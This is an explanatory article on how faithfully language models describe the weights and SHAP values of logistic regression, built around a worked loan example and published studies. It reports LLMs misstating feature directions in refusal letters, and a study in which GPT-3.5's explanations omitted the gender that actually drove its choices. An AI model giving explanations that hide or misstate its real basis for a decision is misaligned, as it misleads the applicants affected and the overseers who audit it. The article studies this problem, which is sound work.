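# How faithfully language models explain the weights of a linear model

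## Logistic regression, and what a faithful explanation of it would be

Logistic regression estimates the probability of an event that either happens or does not, such as a borrower defaulting on a loan. It multiplies each piece of information about a case by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Credit scoring has long relied on it, partly because it is easy to interpret and validate and fits what regulators require (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*). The weights mean little to most borrowers. People increasingly ask large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to explain such numbers in ordinary prose. The explanation will nearly always be fluent, but it may not match the arithmetic. For a logistic regression, anyone who has the weights can check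 whether it does.

### The model and the loan example

A feature is one input to the model, such as income or the number of missed payments. The model multiplies each feature by its own weight, or coefficient, and adds a constant, the intercept, which is the same for everybody. (Google's *Logistic regression*, a teaching page, uses the word "bias" for the intercept.) In symbols:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_n x_n$$

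Here p is the probability of the event, β₀ is the intercept, the other βs are the weights and the xs are the features. The ratio p/(1 − p) is the odds: a probability of 20% means odds of 0.25, or one to four. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds for short. The logarithm is there because a weighted sum can come out at any value, positive or negative, while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. Solving for p gives the logistic function, with z standing for the log-odds:

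$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The probability is 50% at z = 0 and approaches 0% or 100% as z becomes very negative or very positive, without reaching either. A fitting procedure chooses the weights that make the recorded outcomes of past cases as probable as possible.

To turn a probability into a decision, somebody has to choose a threshold. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Logistic Regression* uses 50% in its examples, but the model does not require that value. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) simulated decisions on loans, promotions and schooling with thresholds from 10% to 50%.

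Suppose a lender has a model with four features:

$$\text{log-odds of default} = -2.0 + 0.8\,(\text{missed payments}) - 0.02\,(\text{income}) + 0.03\,(\text{debt ratio}) - 0.4\,(\text{no checking account})$$

Income is in thousands of dollars, and the debt ratio is debt as a percentage of income. The last feature is 1 if an applicant has no checking account and 0 otherwise. The applicant here has missed one payment, earns 50,000 dollars, has a debt ratio of 20% and has no checking account. Each feature's contribution is its weight multiplied by the applicant's value for that feature.

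| Term | Weight | Applicant's value | Contribution to the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | | | −2.0 |
| Missed payments | +0.8 | 1 | +0.8 |
| Income | −0.02 | 50 | −1.0 |
| Debt ratio | +0.03 | 20 | +0.6 |
| No checking account | −0.4 | 1 | −0.4 |
| Total | | | −2.0 |

The four contributions happen to sum to zero, so the log-odds equal the intercept, −2.0. The logistic function turns that into a default risk of 11.9%. The lender refuses anyone above 10%, so it refuses this applicant.

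Weights are hard to interpret because they act on the log-odds, and few people think in log-odds. Molnar's chapter gives the usual translation, which is that raising a feature by one unit, with the others unchanged, multiplies the odds by e to the power of the weight. Each additional missed payment multiplies the odds of default by about 2.2, and lacking a checking account multiplies them by about 0.67. The change in probability depends on the starting probability. A second missed payment would raise this applicant's probability of default from 11.9% to 23.1%, but would raise a 1% probability only to 2.2%.

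*Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two people, Alice at 10% risk and Bob at 25%, who learn that a one-unit rise in some feature multiplies the odds by five. The rise takes Alice to 35.7% and Bob to 62.5%, so if "high risk" starts at 50%, only Bob becomes high risk. A sentence such as "each missed payment adds eleven points to your risk" can therefore be right for one applicant and wrong for another, even though the model's weight is the same for both.

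### Two letters about one refusal

The lender now asks an LLM to write to the applicant. One possible letter runs:

> We declined your application because we estimate your risk of default at about 12%, and our limit is 10%. Your missed payment and your debt-to-income ratio of 20% raised the estimate. Your income and your lack of a checking account lowered it, but not enough.

Another runs:

> We declined your application because we estimate your risk of default at about 12%, and our limit is 10%. Your missed payment and your debt-to-income ratio of 20% raised the estimate, and so did your lack of a checking account, which gives us less to judge your finances by. Your income lowered it, but not by enough.

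The two letters have the same tone, and most readers would probably find the one that gives the missing account as the reason more natural. That letter is wrong, because lacking an account lowers this applicant's log-odds by 0.4. If the applicant opened an account and applied again with everything else the same, the log-odds would rise to −1.6 and the risk to 16.8%, further above the limit than before. Without the missed payment, the risk would have been 5.7% and the lender would have approved the loan.

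The minus sign may seem counterintuitive. Perhaps the lender's past customers without an account there kept their money at another bank, but the formula doesn't contain a reason, and a faithful letter doesn't have to give one. The letter that mentions having "less to judge your finances by" has the direction wrong and adds an invented reason.

In a real counterpart to this example, Van den Bulck and colleagues had LLMs write letters of this kind about German loan applications from the 1970s. Their predictive model was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, so there were no raw weights to pass on. They gave the LLMs SHAP values instead, a widely used form of feature attribution. Each SHAP value is a signed number, calculated with a method from game theory, that shows how much a feature moved one prediction. As in the example, having no checking account counted in the applicant's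 favour, but some of the LLMs presented it as a reason for refusal. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such a statement a "plausible falsehood".

### Faithful, plausible, accurate, fair

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines an explanation as faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind the model's prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. Much later work uses these terms. A logistic regression's only "reasoning" is its weighted sum, so a faithful explanation of one accurately describes that computation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as being convincing regardless of whether the model was correct or the interpretation faithful.

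An explanation can be both faithful and plausible, and the letter that gets the checking account right also reads well. But Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) argue in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* that training favours plausibility in LLMs. They learn from a wide range of human writing and then from human feedback, and both push them towards explanations that people find reasonable. This does no harm where a model's weights agree with common sense, but it becomes a problem where they don't, as with a weight like −0.4.

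Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because it is the most likely to go unchallenged.

Asking readers how good an explanation is therefore doesn't establish whether it is faithful. Neither does measuring whether it helps them decide, as Jacovi and Goldberg show with an imaginary system that highlights words in a text. The system highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because sensible-looking highlights would suggest to them that the answer was right, even though the highlights would have no connection with how the model worked.

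They go further and argue that the test should exclude human judgement altogether, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. That argument is persuasive for a large neural network, but it does not apply to the loan model. A clerk with the table of contributions can see at once which letter is wrong, and the applicant, who has no table, still needs a letter.

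Their other proposal, which applies better here, is that researchers treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because an explanation is normally an approximation that leaves something out. Even the correct letter omits how much each feature mattered. Checking each claim in a text, such as the direction, value or rank it gives a feature, is therefore more precise than judging the whole text "faithful" or "unfaithful".

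Whether an explanation is faithful doesn't depend on how good the model is. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US standards agency NIST, separates explanation accuracy from decision accuracy. The refused applicant might have repaid the loan in full. The refusal would then have been a mistake, but the correct letter would still accurately describe how the lender reached it. A lender with an excellent model could also send a letter that gives false reasons for its decision.

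Fairness is also separate from faithfulness. If the lender's formula added 0.5 to the log-odds of everyone over sixty, a faithful explanation would have to mention the penalty, and would be useful because it did. Letters about a fair model can still be unfair. Van den Bulck and colleagues kept attributes such as sex and age out of their predictive models and still found that some LLMs wrote less faithful explanations for some groups than for others. They recommend auditing the explanations separately from the model.

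### The whole model or one decision

Phillips and colleagues use logistic regression to illustrate the difference between explaining a model and explaining one of its decisions. The weights explain how the model treats every possible input, as in "Missed payments raise the risk of default." The weights combined with one person's values explain the output for that person, as in "Your missed payment raised our estimate."

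An explanation can shift from describing the model's weights to giving reasons for a particular decision without anyone noticing. An LLM told that missed payments carry a large positive weight might list them among the reasons for refusing an applicant who has never missed one. That reason would be false even though the claim about the weight is true, because missed payments add 0.8 × 0 = 0 to this applicant's score.

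Explaining a single decision also requires a baseline. The contributions in the table are measured from zero, and compared with an income of zero, any income lowers the risk. Compared with an average applicant who earns 70,000 dollars, an income of 50,000 raises the log-odds by 0.4. Both statements are correct, and a careful letter would state which comparison it used. The claim about the checking account holds under either baseline. The feature for having no checking account has a negative weight, and the applicant's value of 1 cannot be below the average, so having no account cannot have raised the risk. The order of importance does depend on such choices, and there are several defensible ways to rank the same features.

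### What the language model has to go on

Studies under the heading of "LLM explanations" set LLMs three quite different tasks, and results from one say little about the others.

In the simplest setup, the LLM receives the weights or the feature attributions and only has to put them into words. Geng and colleagues call this using the LLM as a translator. They trained a logistic regression on 39,239 consumer loans with 24 features, computed each feature's contribution for each loan, and gave LLMs the ranked list to reproduce. They did the same with SHAP values from a more complex model. The letters in Van den Bulck and colleagues' study are also translations. The prompt contained the three features with the largest SHAP values, their signs and sizes, the applicant's profile and the threshold. This was all the information the LLM needed, so a reversed sign in a letter means the LLM misreported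 its input.

Other researchers withhold those numbers, so the LLM has to work out which features matter from the model's behaviour. Kroeger, Ley and colleagues (*In-Context Explainers*, 2023) showed GPT-4 sixteen slightly altered versions of a case and the model's output for each, then asked which features drove the output. They labelled the features A, B, C and so on.

The weights of a logistic regression can be calculated from exact probabilities. The loan formula has five unknown numbers, so the probabilities for five suitably different applicants are enough to calculate all of them. The sample prompts that Kroeger and colleagues print contain only outputs of 0 or 1, which narrow down the weights but don't determine them. Geng and colleagues also tested LLMs without the rankings, but kept the real feature names. Given real names, an LLM can fall back on what it has read about credit and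 describe a typical lender's model instead of the one it was asked to explain.

In the remaining task, the LLM explains its own decision rather than a separate model. This is called a self-explanation. In *Walk the Talk?* (2025), Matton, Ness and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the 26-year-old woman over the 54-year-old man in 74% of 100 trials, and its explanations cited age, traits and skills. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. None of the explanations in either version mentioned gender.

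An LLM's explanation of its own predictions can be inaccurate even when the task involves nothing sensitive. In an experiment reported in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026), an LLM predicted outcomes on 20 small two-feature datasets and described the rule it was using. On four of the datasets, its predictions mostly fit the data, but the rule it described, though plausible, would have put the boundary somewhere else.

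*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that a language model's decision process is not directly observable, so researchers use indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and can reach different conclusions. One way around this is to teach the LLM a linear rule. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained LLMs on choices that followed randomly generated weights for attributes such as a flat's ceiling height and floor area. They then fitted logistic regressions to the LLMs' later choices to estimate the weights the LLMs had learned, and compared these estimates with the weights the LLMs reported.

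### Why start with a linear model

In a logistic regression, the contributions and the intercept add up exactly to the log-odds, which Geng and colleagues describe as a "complete and exact attribution". This makes an LLM's explanation easier to check. Kroeger and colleagues could compare the LLM's list of top features directly with the coefficients of a logistic regression. They had no such reference for neural networks, so they perturbed the features the LLM named and measured how much the prediction changed.

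Many explanation methods for neural networks also assume that each part of the input contributes independently of the rest. Jacovi and Goldberg report this assumption without endorsing it. In a logistic regression, it holds by construction as long as contributions are measured in log-odds.

Jacovi and Goldberg warn against trusting a model just because someone calls it "inherently interpretable". For logistic regression, that claim is easy to test by recomputing a prediction by hand. But the claim covers only the weights, not the paragraph an LLM writes about them.

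Logistic regression makes for a clean test, but also an easy one. An LLM that describes four weights correctly may still fail on a model in which features interact. Geng and colleagues found that worked examples in the prompt brought LLMs closer to the logistic regression's rankings but did not consistently do so for their more complex model. Failure on the easy test is therefore better evidence about how an LLM would explain other models than success is. If an LLM reverses the sign of −0.4 when given the number, the complexity of the model cannot be the reason.

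## Which factors the model relies on, computed from its weights

Checking a letter's claim that missed payments mattered most requires first working out which feature mattered most. For a logistic regression this takes only a few multiplications, but the ranking of the features can depend on which multiplications are used.

### Four rankings of the same four features

The loan example needs two more facts about each feature: its average among the lender's applicants, and its standard deviation, which measures how widely applicants differ. Suppose the average applicant has missed 0.3 payments, earns 70,000 dollars and has a debt ratio of 15%, and 40% of applicants have no checking account. The standard deviations are 1.0 for missed payments, 35,000 dollars for income, 8 percentage points for debt ratio and 0.49 for having no checking account. The centred contribution in the last column is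 the weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average.

| Feature | Weight | Weight × standard deviation | Contribution | Centred contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | +0.8 (1st) | +0.80 (1st) | +0.8 (2nd) | +0.56 (1st) |
| Income | −0.02 (4th) | −0.70 (2nd) | −1.0 (1st) | +0.40 (2nd) |
| Debt ratio | +0.03 (3rd) | +0.24 (3rd) | +0.6 (3rd) | +0.15 (4th) |
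| No checking account | −0.4 (2nd) | −0.20 (4th) | −0.4 (4th) | −0.24 (3rd) |

No two columns give the same order. Income comes last, second or first, and the missing account comes second, third or last.

The ranking by raw weights is the least useful because it depends on the units. If the lender recorded the debt ratio as a fraction, 0.20 instead of 20, its weight would become 3.0 and the feature would move from third place to first, though the predictions would be the same. Multiplying each weight by its feature's standard deviation removes the units. The result shows how much a feature typically separates one applicant from another, which depends on both the model and its population. Salih and Wang (2024), in *Are Linear Regression Models White Box and Interpretable?*, object that such standardised weights no longer describe a change anyone can picture, so readers can only compare their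 sizes. That is a fair criticism of using them in a letter, but a ranking only requires comparing sizes.

The other two columns concern this applicant. They differ only in the baseline, zero or the average, which is why income lowers the log-odds by 1.0 in one and raises them by 0.40 in the other. Had the applicant earned 70,000 dollars, the risk would have been 8.3% and the lender would have approved the loan. So a letter could truthfully list a below-average income among the reasons for refusal. Zero is an odd point of comparison for income but a natural one for missed payments, so neither baseline suits every feature. (Whom a lender should compare an applicant with is partly a legal matter.)

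*Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI* (2023) addresses part of this confusion by using "importance" for a feature's weight and "influence" for the amount by which the feature moved one prediction. Its example is a grade average in which each course is weighted by its credits. A course worth many credits is important for every student's average, but its influence is zero for a student who got exactly the average mark in it.

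Salih and Wang also argue that linear models lack local explanations (explanations of single cases) because the fitted weights describe all cases at once. But the last two columns of the table do explain a single applicant's score.

### Why SHAP values of a linear model are centred contributions

The centred contributions add up to 0.87, which is the difference between this applicant's log-odds (−2.0) and those of someone who is average on every feature (−2.87, a risk of 5.4%). SHAP values divide up the same kind of difference, and for a linear model with independent features they equal the centred contributions.

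Shapley values, the game-theory method behind SHAP, share out a payoff among players who earned it together. In SHAP the players are the features. Let S be any set of features, and let v(S) be the output one would expect from the model knowing only the applicant's values for the features in S. The Shapley value of feature j is a weighted average, over all sets S that leave out j, of how much the expected output changes when j joins the set. In a linear model with independent features,

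$$v(S) = \beta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \beta_i x_i + \sum_{i \notin S} \beta_i E[x_i]$$

where E[xᵢ] is the average of feature i. Linearity allows each unknown feature to be replaced by its average. Independence ensures that knowing the applicant's income does not change what one expects the debt ratio to be. When feature j joins the set, its term changes from βⱼE[xⱼ] to βⱼxⱼ and every other term stays as it was:

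$$v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S) = \beta_j \,(x_j - E[x_j])$$

The right-hand side does not depend on S, so the weighted average is an average of identical numbers, and the Shapley value equals the centred contribution. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) gives this proof. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), the paper that introduced SHAP, states the result as a corollary and credits it to Štrumbelj and Kononenko. The terms add up to the prediction only if the sum starts from the average output, −2.87 here, and not from the intercept alone, as the 2017 paper has it. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, computed both sides of the equality for a logistic regression with 32,768 inputs and found that they agreed to within a millionth.

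*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes that another common baseline sets every feature to zero. With that baseline, the formula gives each feature's weight times its value, which is its plain contribution.

Because of this identity, experiments on SHAP tables are also evidence about linear models. An LLM that reads a SHAP table for a logistic regression sees the same kind of numbers as in the last column of the loan table. The letters that Van den Bulck and colleagues studied are less direct evidence, because their SHAP values came from a random forest. In a random forest, the change from adding a feature depends on which others are already in the set, so a SHAP value doesn't correspond to a single weight. The LLM still had to report signed numbers correctly, and its errors at that task are relevant to linear models too. Neither kind of experiment shows whether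 an LLM can compute centred contributions from raw weights, which requires the feature averages and some arithmetic.

Correlation between features can also weaken the link, depending on the version of SHAP. The identity always holds for versions that treat features as independent, even when they aren't. It can fail for "conditional" versions, which take the correlation into account. Suppose a model uses only one of two nearly identical features. Knowing either feature reveals the other, so whichever is added first changes the expected output by the full amount and the second changes nothing. Averaged over both orders, each gets half the credit. In a simulation in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, a feature with a weight of zero received as much credit as the correlated feature that the model used. An LLM that accurately repeated these attributions would name a factor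 the model ignores.

Shapley values also depend on the output scale. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) defines separate values for the log-odds, the probability and the yes-or-no decision. The identity holds only for the log-odds. Starting from the average applicant, the missed payment raises the risk by 3.7 percentage points if it is added first and 4.7 if it is added last, but it adds 0.56 to the log-odds either way. For the decision itself, counting a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0, the Shapley values are 7/12 for the missed payment, 5/12 for income, 1/12 for the debt ratio and −1/12 for the missing account. The values for the debt ratio and the missing account are equal in size here, but not in any column of the table.

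### One weight, different changes in probability

Each missed payment multiplies the odds by 2.2. This factor is called an odds ratio, and it is easy to misread as "2.2 times as likely". That reading is nearly right for someone whose risk is 1%, but for someone at 50%, one more missed payment raises the risk to 69%, which is only 1.4 times as high.

The effect of a feature on the probability depends on the starting probability, because the slope of the logistic function at probability p is p(1 − p). A small change in a feature moves the probability by roughly that slope times the weight times the change. The slope is 0.25 at a probability of 50%, 0.105 at the applicant's 11.9% and 0.0099 at 1%. An extra 1,000 dollars of income therefore lowers the risk by about 0.5 percentage points at 50%, 0.2 at 11.9% and 0.02 at 1%. Since the starting probability depends on all the features, the effect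 of income in percentage points depends on how many payments the applicant has missed, even though the formula has no term that combines the two.

Dervovic and colleagues conclude that logistic models are less interpretable than people assume. They tested this on 36 AI researchers and practitioners at their own firm, JP Morgan. Participants saw the raw weights of small two-feature models, along with an input and its output, and predicted how the output would change when one feature changed. Half the models were logistic regressions. The other half were straight-line approximations of them, which the researchers call linearised additive models, where a one-unit rise in a feature always changes the output by the same number of percentage points.

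Participants did only slightly better on the direction of change with the straight-line models than with the logistic models (the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 3 to 16 percentage points). The advantage was larger for the size of the change, between 23 and 50 points. For the logistic models, the most common answer about size was "don't know", followed by wrong answers. This suggests that people can use a table of weights to tell the direction of a change but not its size. However, the participants did not know what kind of model they were looking at, so they had no reason to apply the logistic function. The study is therefore stronger evidence of how little weights convey without the formula than of how well an analyst who knew the formula would do.

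The straight-line version divides every weight by about 5.2 and cuts the result off at 0% and 100%. It gives the loan applicant a risk of 11.5%, close to the true 11.9%, but it gives exactly zero to everyone whose true risk is below about 7%, including the average applicant. A lender with a 10% limit might want to tell those applicants apart.

### When features overlap

The lender might add a fifth feature, the number of late payments reported by a credit bureau, which nearly always equals the lender's own count of missed payments. The weights on the lender's count and the bureau's count could then be 0.8 and 0, 0.4 and 0.4, or 2.0 and −1.2. All three models make identical predictions when the two counts agree, so only data from the few applicants whose counts differ can distinguish the models. With weights of 2.0 and −1.2, an accurate letter would have to report that the bureau's late payment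 counted in the applicant's favour.

Statisticians call this overlap multicollinearity. It can produce opposite signs even when both features point the same way on their own. In an ordinary linear regression on two standardised features with correlation r between them, whose correlations with the outcome are R₁ and R₂, the weights are

$$w_1 = \frac{R_1 - rR_2}{1-r^2}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{R_2 - rR_1}{1-r^2}$$

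With r = 0.95, R₁ = 0.50 and R₂ = 0.45, the weights are +0.74 and −0.26. If R₁ changes to 0.49 and R₂ to 0.48, the weights become +0.35 and +0.15. Drawing another sample could easily change R₁ and R₂ by that much.

In *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*, Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted linear regressions, not logistic ones, mainly to two real physics datasets with 81 and 60 features. They refitted each model on 500 resampled datasets, each with ten times as many cases as features. The models predicted well, but their weights often varied between samples by at least their average size.

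Increasing the data to 200 cases per feature stabilized the weights, but similar features still had weights with opposite signs. For example, in a model that predicts the temperature at which a material becomes superconducting, the mean and the geometric mean of the atomic mass had weights with opposite signs, even though they carry almost the same information and correlate with the outcome in the same direction.

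The variance inflation factor is a standard warning measure for correlated features. It equals 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of a feature's variation that the other features can predict. Analysts often treat values above 10 as a warning, and the two features in the small example just reach that threshold. In the superconductor data, one feature had one of the largest weights but a factor of about 10,000, so treating its weight as a measure of importance would have been a serious mistake.

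Logistic regression can have the same problem, because it also uses the features only through their weighted sum. The weights still describe the fitted model correctly. If they are 2.0 and −1.2, the model does add one count and subtract the other, each scaled by its weight. But an explanation that treats the two counts as separate factors will be fragile. Reporting their combined contribution, +0.8, avoids this.

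Regularisation, a penalty on large weights during fitting, is the usual remedy. Ridge regression penalises the squares of the weights, which tends to share weight between duplicates and dampens the swings in sign. Sharma and colleagues caution that changing the penalty's strength can still change the pattern of weights a great deal while hardly affecting the predictions. The L1 penalty instead sets many weights to exactly zero. Xie and Al-Moubayed used it and kept about 1,300 to 1,400 of their 32,768 weights, but the set they kept changed from fit to fit unless they fixed the random seed. A feature with zero weight is not used in that particular fit but may still be informative.

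Categorical features need similar care. Models usually represent a feature such as housing by a set of yes-or-no columns (a one-hot group) and leave one category out as the reference. Suppose owning is the reference, renting has a weight of +0.5 and other housing has +0.2. If the lender makes renting the reference instead, owning gets −0.5, other housing gets −0.3 and the intercept absorbs the difference. The predictions are the same, but a renter's contribution falls from 0.5 to 0. The centred contribution of the whole group, which subtracts the average across applicants, does not change. If 50% of applicants own, 40% rent and 10% have other housing, it is +0.28 for a renter under either coding. The average is an artificial baseline, though, because each applicant has only one type of housing.

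### Weights and causes

A weight describes how the model's output changes with a feature, not what would happen to a person if the feature changed. Epidemiologists call one form of this confusion the "Table 2 fallacy", after the table in which medical papers usually list their adjusted estimates. Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, warned that presenting several estimates from one regression side by side invites readers to interpret them all the same way.

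*The Table 2 Fallacy*, a DAGitty teaching page, describes a researcher who wants the effect of X on Y and includes Z in the model because it influences both. If nothing else interferes, the weight of X estimates the effect of X, but the weight of Z leaves out the part of Z's effect that runs through X, because the model holds X fixed. In the loan model, low income may cause people to miss payments. Income's weight of −0.02 covers only what income adds among applicants with the same number of missed payments, so a rise in income might reduce defaults by more than the weight suggests.

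*Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* (Vera-Ponce and Ballena-Caicedo, 2026) points out that controlling for a common consequence of two things can create an association between them where none existed. It adds that including a new feature in a model can change the odds ratios of other features even if the new feature confounds nothing. For example, Alice's and Bob's odds both rise fivefold, but in a population made up half of people like Alice and half of people like Bob, the average risk rises from 17.5% to 49.1%, which is an odds ratio of only 4.5. A model with no feature that distinguishes the two types would learn 4.5 instead of 5.

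*The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) describes a real example from medicine, a New Zealand model of cardiovascular risk built on data from over 400,000 patients. The model gives a woman who takes blood-pressure medication a five-year risk of 11%, and an otherwise identical woman who doesn't take it 8%. Stopping the medication would still be a bad idea, because people take it after having high blood pressure, and in the model the medication partly stands in for that history. In a British model of covid-19 deaths, current smoking had a weight that lowered the predicted risk, probably in part because the model also included the lung diseases that smoking causes. The model's developers warned against a causal reading, but policymakers at first took smoking to be protective, and France nearly left smokers out of its shielding policy.

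An LLM can faithfully explain the New Zealand model by saying "her medication raised the model's estimate", but if it says "her medication raised her risk", it adds a causal claim that no weight can support. Vera-Ponce and Ballena-Caicedo recommend wording such as "was associated with a lower probability in the adjusted model" over "was a protective factor".

### Probes inside a language model

Researchers also fit linear models to the activations of LLMs, which are the numbers each layer produces as the LLM processes text. A linear probe is a linear classifier, often a logistic regression, that learns to predict something from these activations, such as whether a film review is positive. Its weights show exactly what the probe uses, but not whether the LLM uses the same activations to produce its answers. Researchers can test that by changing the activations and observing the output.

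Xie and Al-Moubayed did this with GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards. They used a sparse autoencoder, which represents the model's activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then trained a logistic regression on these features to classify film reviews, and it classified 76% of them correctly. Finally, they increased 116 of the features one by one and measured how far each change shifted the LLM's output between the words "wonderful" and "awful".

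The raw probe weights predicted the direction of the shift moderately well, with a rank correlation of 0.41, but hardly predicted its size (0.10). SHAP values predicted the size better (0.26) but not the direction (−0.05). The two stronger correlations remained significant after correction for multiple testing. When the researchers repeated the test ten times with 20 randomly chosen features, none of the 80 individual results were significant after correction, although the average correlation between weights and direction was still 0.32. The evidence is thin because it comes from one small model, one layer and one task.

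SHAP may also have failed on direction for a simple arithmetical reason. A feature's centred contributions average zero over the population used to centre them. The researchers averaged signed SHAP values over 2,000 reviews, with a baseline from 100 others, so each feature's score was its weight times a chance difference between its averages in the two samples. The sign of that difference is close to random, which would erase the direction contained in the weight, but its size would still tend to be larger for features that vary more. SHAP values for single reviews avoid this problem. In a related test that switched off features active in a review, they did track direction, though weakly (0.14).

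Larger models also show a gap between probe and LLM. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared directions for detecting a concept in the activations of three LLMs (8 to 12 billion parameters) with directions for changing the LLMs' behaviour by adding a multiple of the direction to the activations. The best direction for detection was not the best for changing behaviour in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. For truthfulness, the best probe shifted answers only 21% to 64% as much as the plain difference between the average activations for true and false statements, when both had the same side effect on unrelated text. For sentiment, the two did about equally well. Sadeghi and Becker computed their probes from a formula instead of training them, so the figures may differ for a fitted logistic regression.

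They attribute this to overlapping features. Suppose one activation rises with both positive sentiment and review length, and another rises with length alone. The best probe subtracts the second from the first to cancel out length, so the second gets a large negative weight even though it carries no information about sentiment. Pushing the second activation down may not make the LLM more positive.

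Other attempts to steer LLMs with probes have had mixed results. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested seven ways of choosing a direction, including using the probe's own weights. In small evaluations, all seven changed the outputs, but not in the intended way. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a success with a direction learned from 200 questions to track whether answers were correct. On 617 other questions, going from the strongest negative setting to the strongest positive one shifted results by 9.1 percentage points, while a random direction shifted them by less than one.

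## Scoring a written explanation against the weights

Anyone with a table of contributions can check a written explanation by comparing each claim with the table. Burton, Al Moubayed and Enshaei, in *Natural Language Explanations for Machine Learning Classification Decisions*, trained language models to put such tables into words, then checked a sample of the results by hand for errors. Checking by hand is too slow for thousands of explanations, so Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, used a second LLM to read them. They worked with SHAP values from random forests rather than raw weights, but the procedure suits any table of signed contributions, including one computed from a logistic regression.

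### One faulty letter, scored by hand

In their procedure, the writing LLM receives the four features with the largest SHAP values, along with each feature's value for the case and its average. Its instructions are to make each feature's rank and direction clear and to suggest why the feature might have had that effect. A second LLM, the extractor, then receives the finished text and a list of the model's features, but not the SHAP values. For each feature in the text, it records the implied rank, the direction, the feature's value if given, and any reason offered. A simple program compares the rank, direction and value with the original table.

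Suppose an LLM wrote this to the refused loan applicant:

> The main reason for our decision was your one missed payment, which raised our estimate of your risk. Your debt ratio of 25% came next and also raised it. Your lack of a checking account raised it a little further, because people without one often find it harder to keep track of their money. Your income mattered least and lowered the estimate.

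The comparison with the applicant's contributions, measured from zero, looks like this:

| Feature | Rank: letter / table | Direction: letter / table | Value: letter / table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 1 / 2 | raised / raised | 1 / 1 |
| Debt ratio | 2 / 3 | raised / raised | 25% / 20% |
| No checking account | 3 / 4 | raised / lowered | yes / yes |
| Income | 4 / 1 | lowered / lowered | not stated / 50,000 dollars |

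Each score is the number of correct claims divided by the number of claims the extractor found. Sign accuracy is 3 out of 4, or 75%. The letter doesn't state the income, so value accuracy is 2 out of 3, or 67%. Rank accuracy is 0 out of 4.

The zero for rank looks harsh, because the letter's only mistake is placing income last instead of first, which shifts the other three features up by one. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues caution that even a simple swap of two features counts as two errors, and they suggest Kendall's tau, which compares features in pairs, as a possible refinement. The letter has three of its six pairs in the right order, which seems a fairer description. Ranking four features at random gives an average rank accuracy of 25%, and guessing directions gives an average sign accuracy of 50%.

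The direction of a feature's effect depends on the outcome. A feature that raises the log-odds of default lowers the log-odds of approval by the same amount, so "your income had a positive effect" could mean that income raised the chance of approval or that it raised the risk of default. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by telling the writing LLM which outcome to describe.

### Where the extraction goes wrong

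To test their extractor, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues shuffled the SHAP values among the features in 60 tables and had an LLM write texts from the shuffled versions. All 60 texts were flagged as faulty when checked against the true tables. They then ran the extractor on 60 texts that team members had written. It flagged eight. Seven of these contained real mistakes or wording too unclear to score, and one was a false alarm.

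The perfect result on the shuffled tables is only weak evidence that the extractor would notice one reversed sign in an otherwise correct letter. A text counted as faulty if a single rank or direction disagreed with the table, and shuffling usually produces several disagreements at once.

Van den Bulck and colleagues provide better evidence. They reused the three scores in their study of fairness and checked 100 randomly chosen extractions by hand. Ninety-four were entirely correct. The other six contained three wrong values, one wrong sign, one wrong choice of the top three features and one missed probability. This error rate matters little when comparing a weak LLM with a strong one, but it could hide the difference between two LLMs that both make very few mistakes. The researchers also rechecked the extractions behind every statistically significant difference they reported. They chose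 an extractor from a company whose models had written none of the texts, because LLMs tend to favour writing from their own model family.

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) uses the scores to have LLMs correct their own texts, but the scores were inconsistent. The extractor found 31 faulty texts in a set of 100 on one run and 30 on another, even with its randomness set to zero. Different LLMs also gave different scores to the same texts. He and Martens therefore have five LLMs extract the claims independently and take a majority vote.

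Sometimes the text itself is unclear about which factors mattered most. In one of their examples, about a football team's chances of an award, possession "slightly" improved the odds and 13 attempts on goal gave a "minor" boost. Those words don't show which mattered more. Another text listed a student's past failures last of four factors but introduced them with "most critically", so the order and the wording contradict each other. Calling a factor "the second most important factor" avoids both problems, though it is less elegant.

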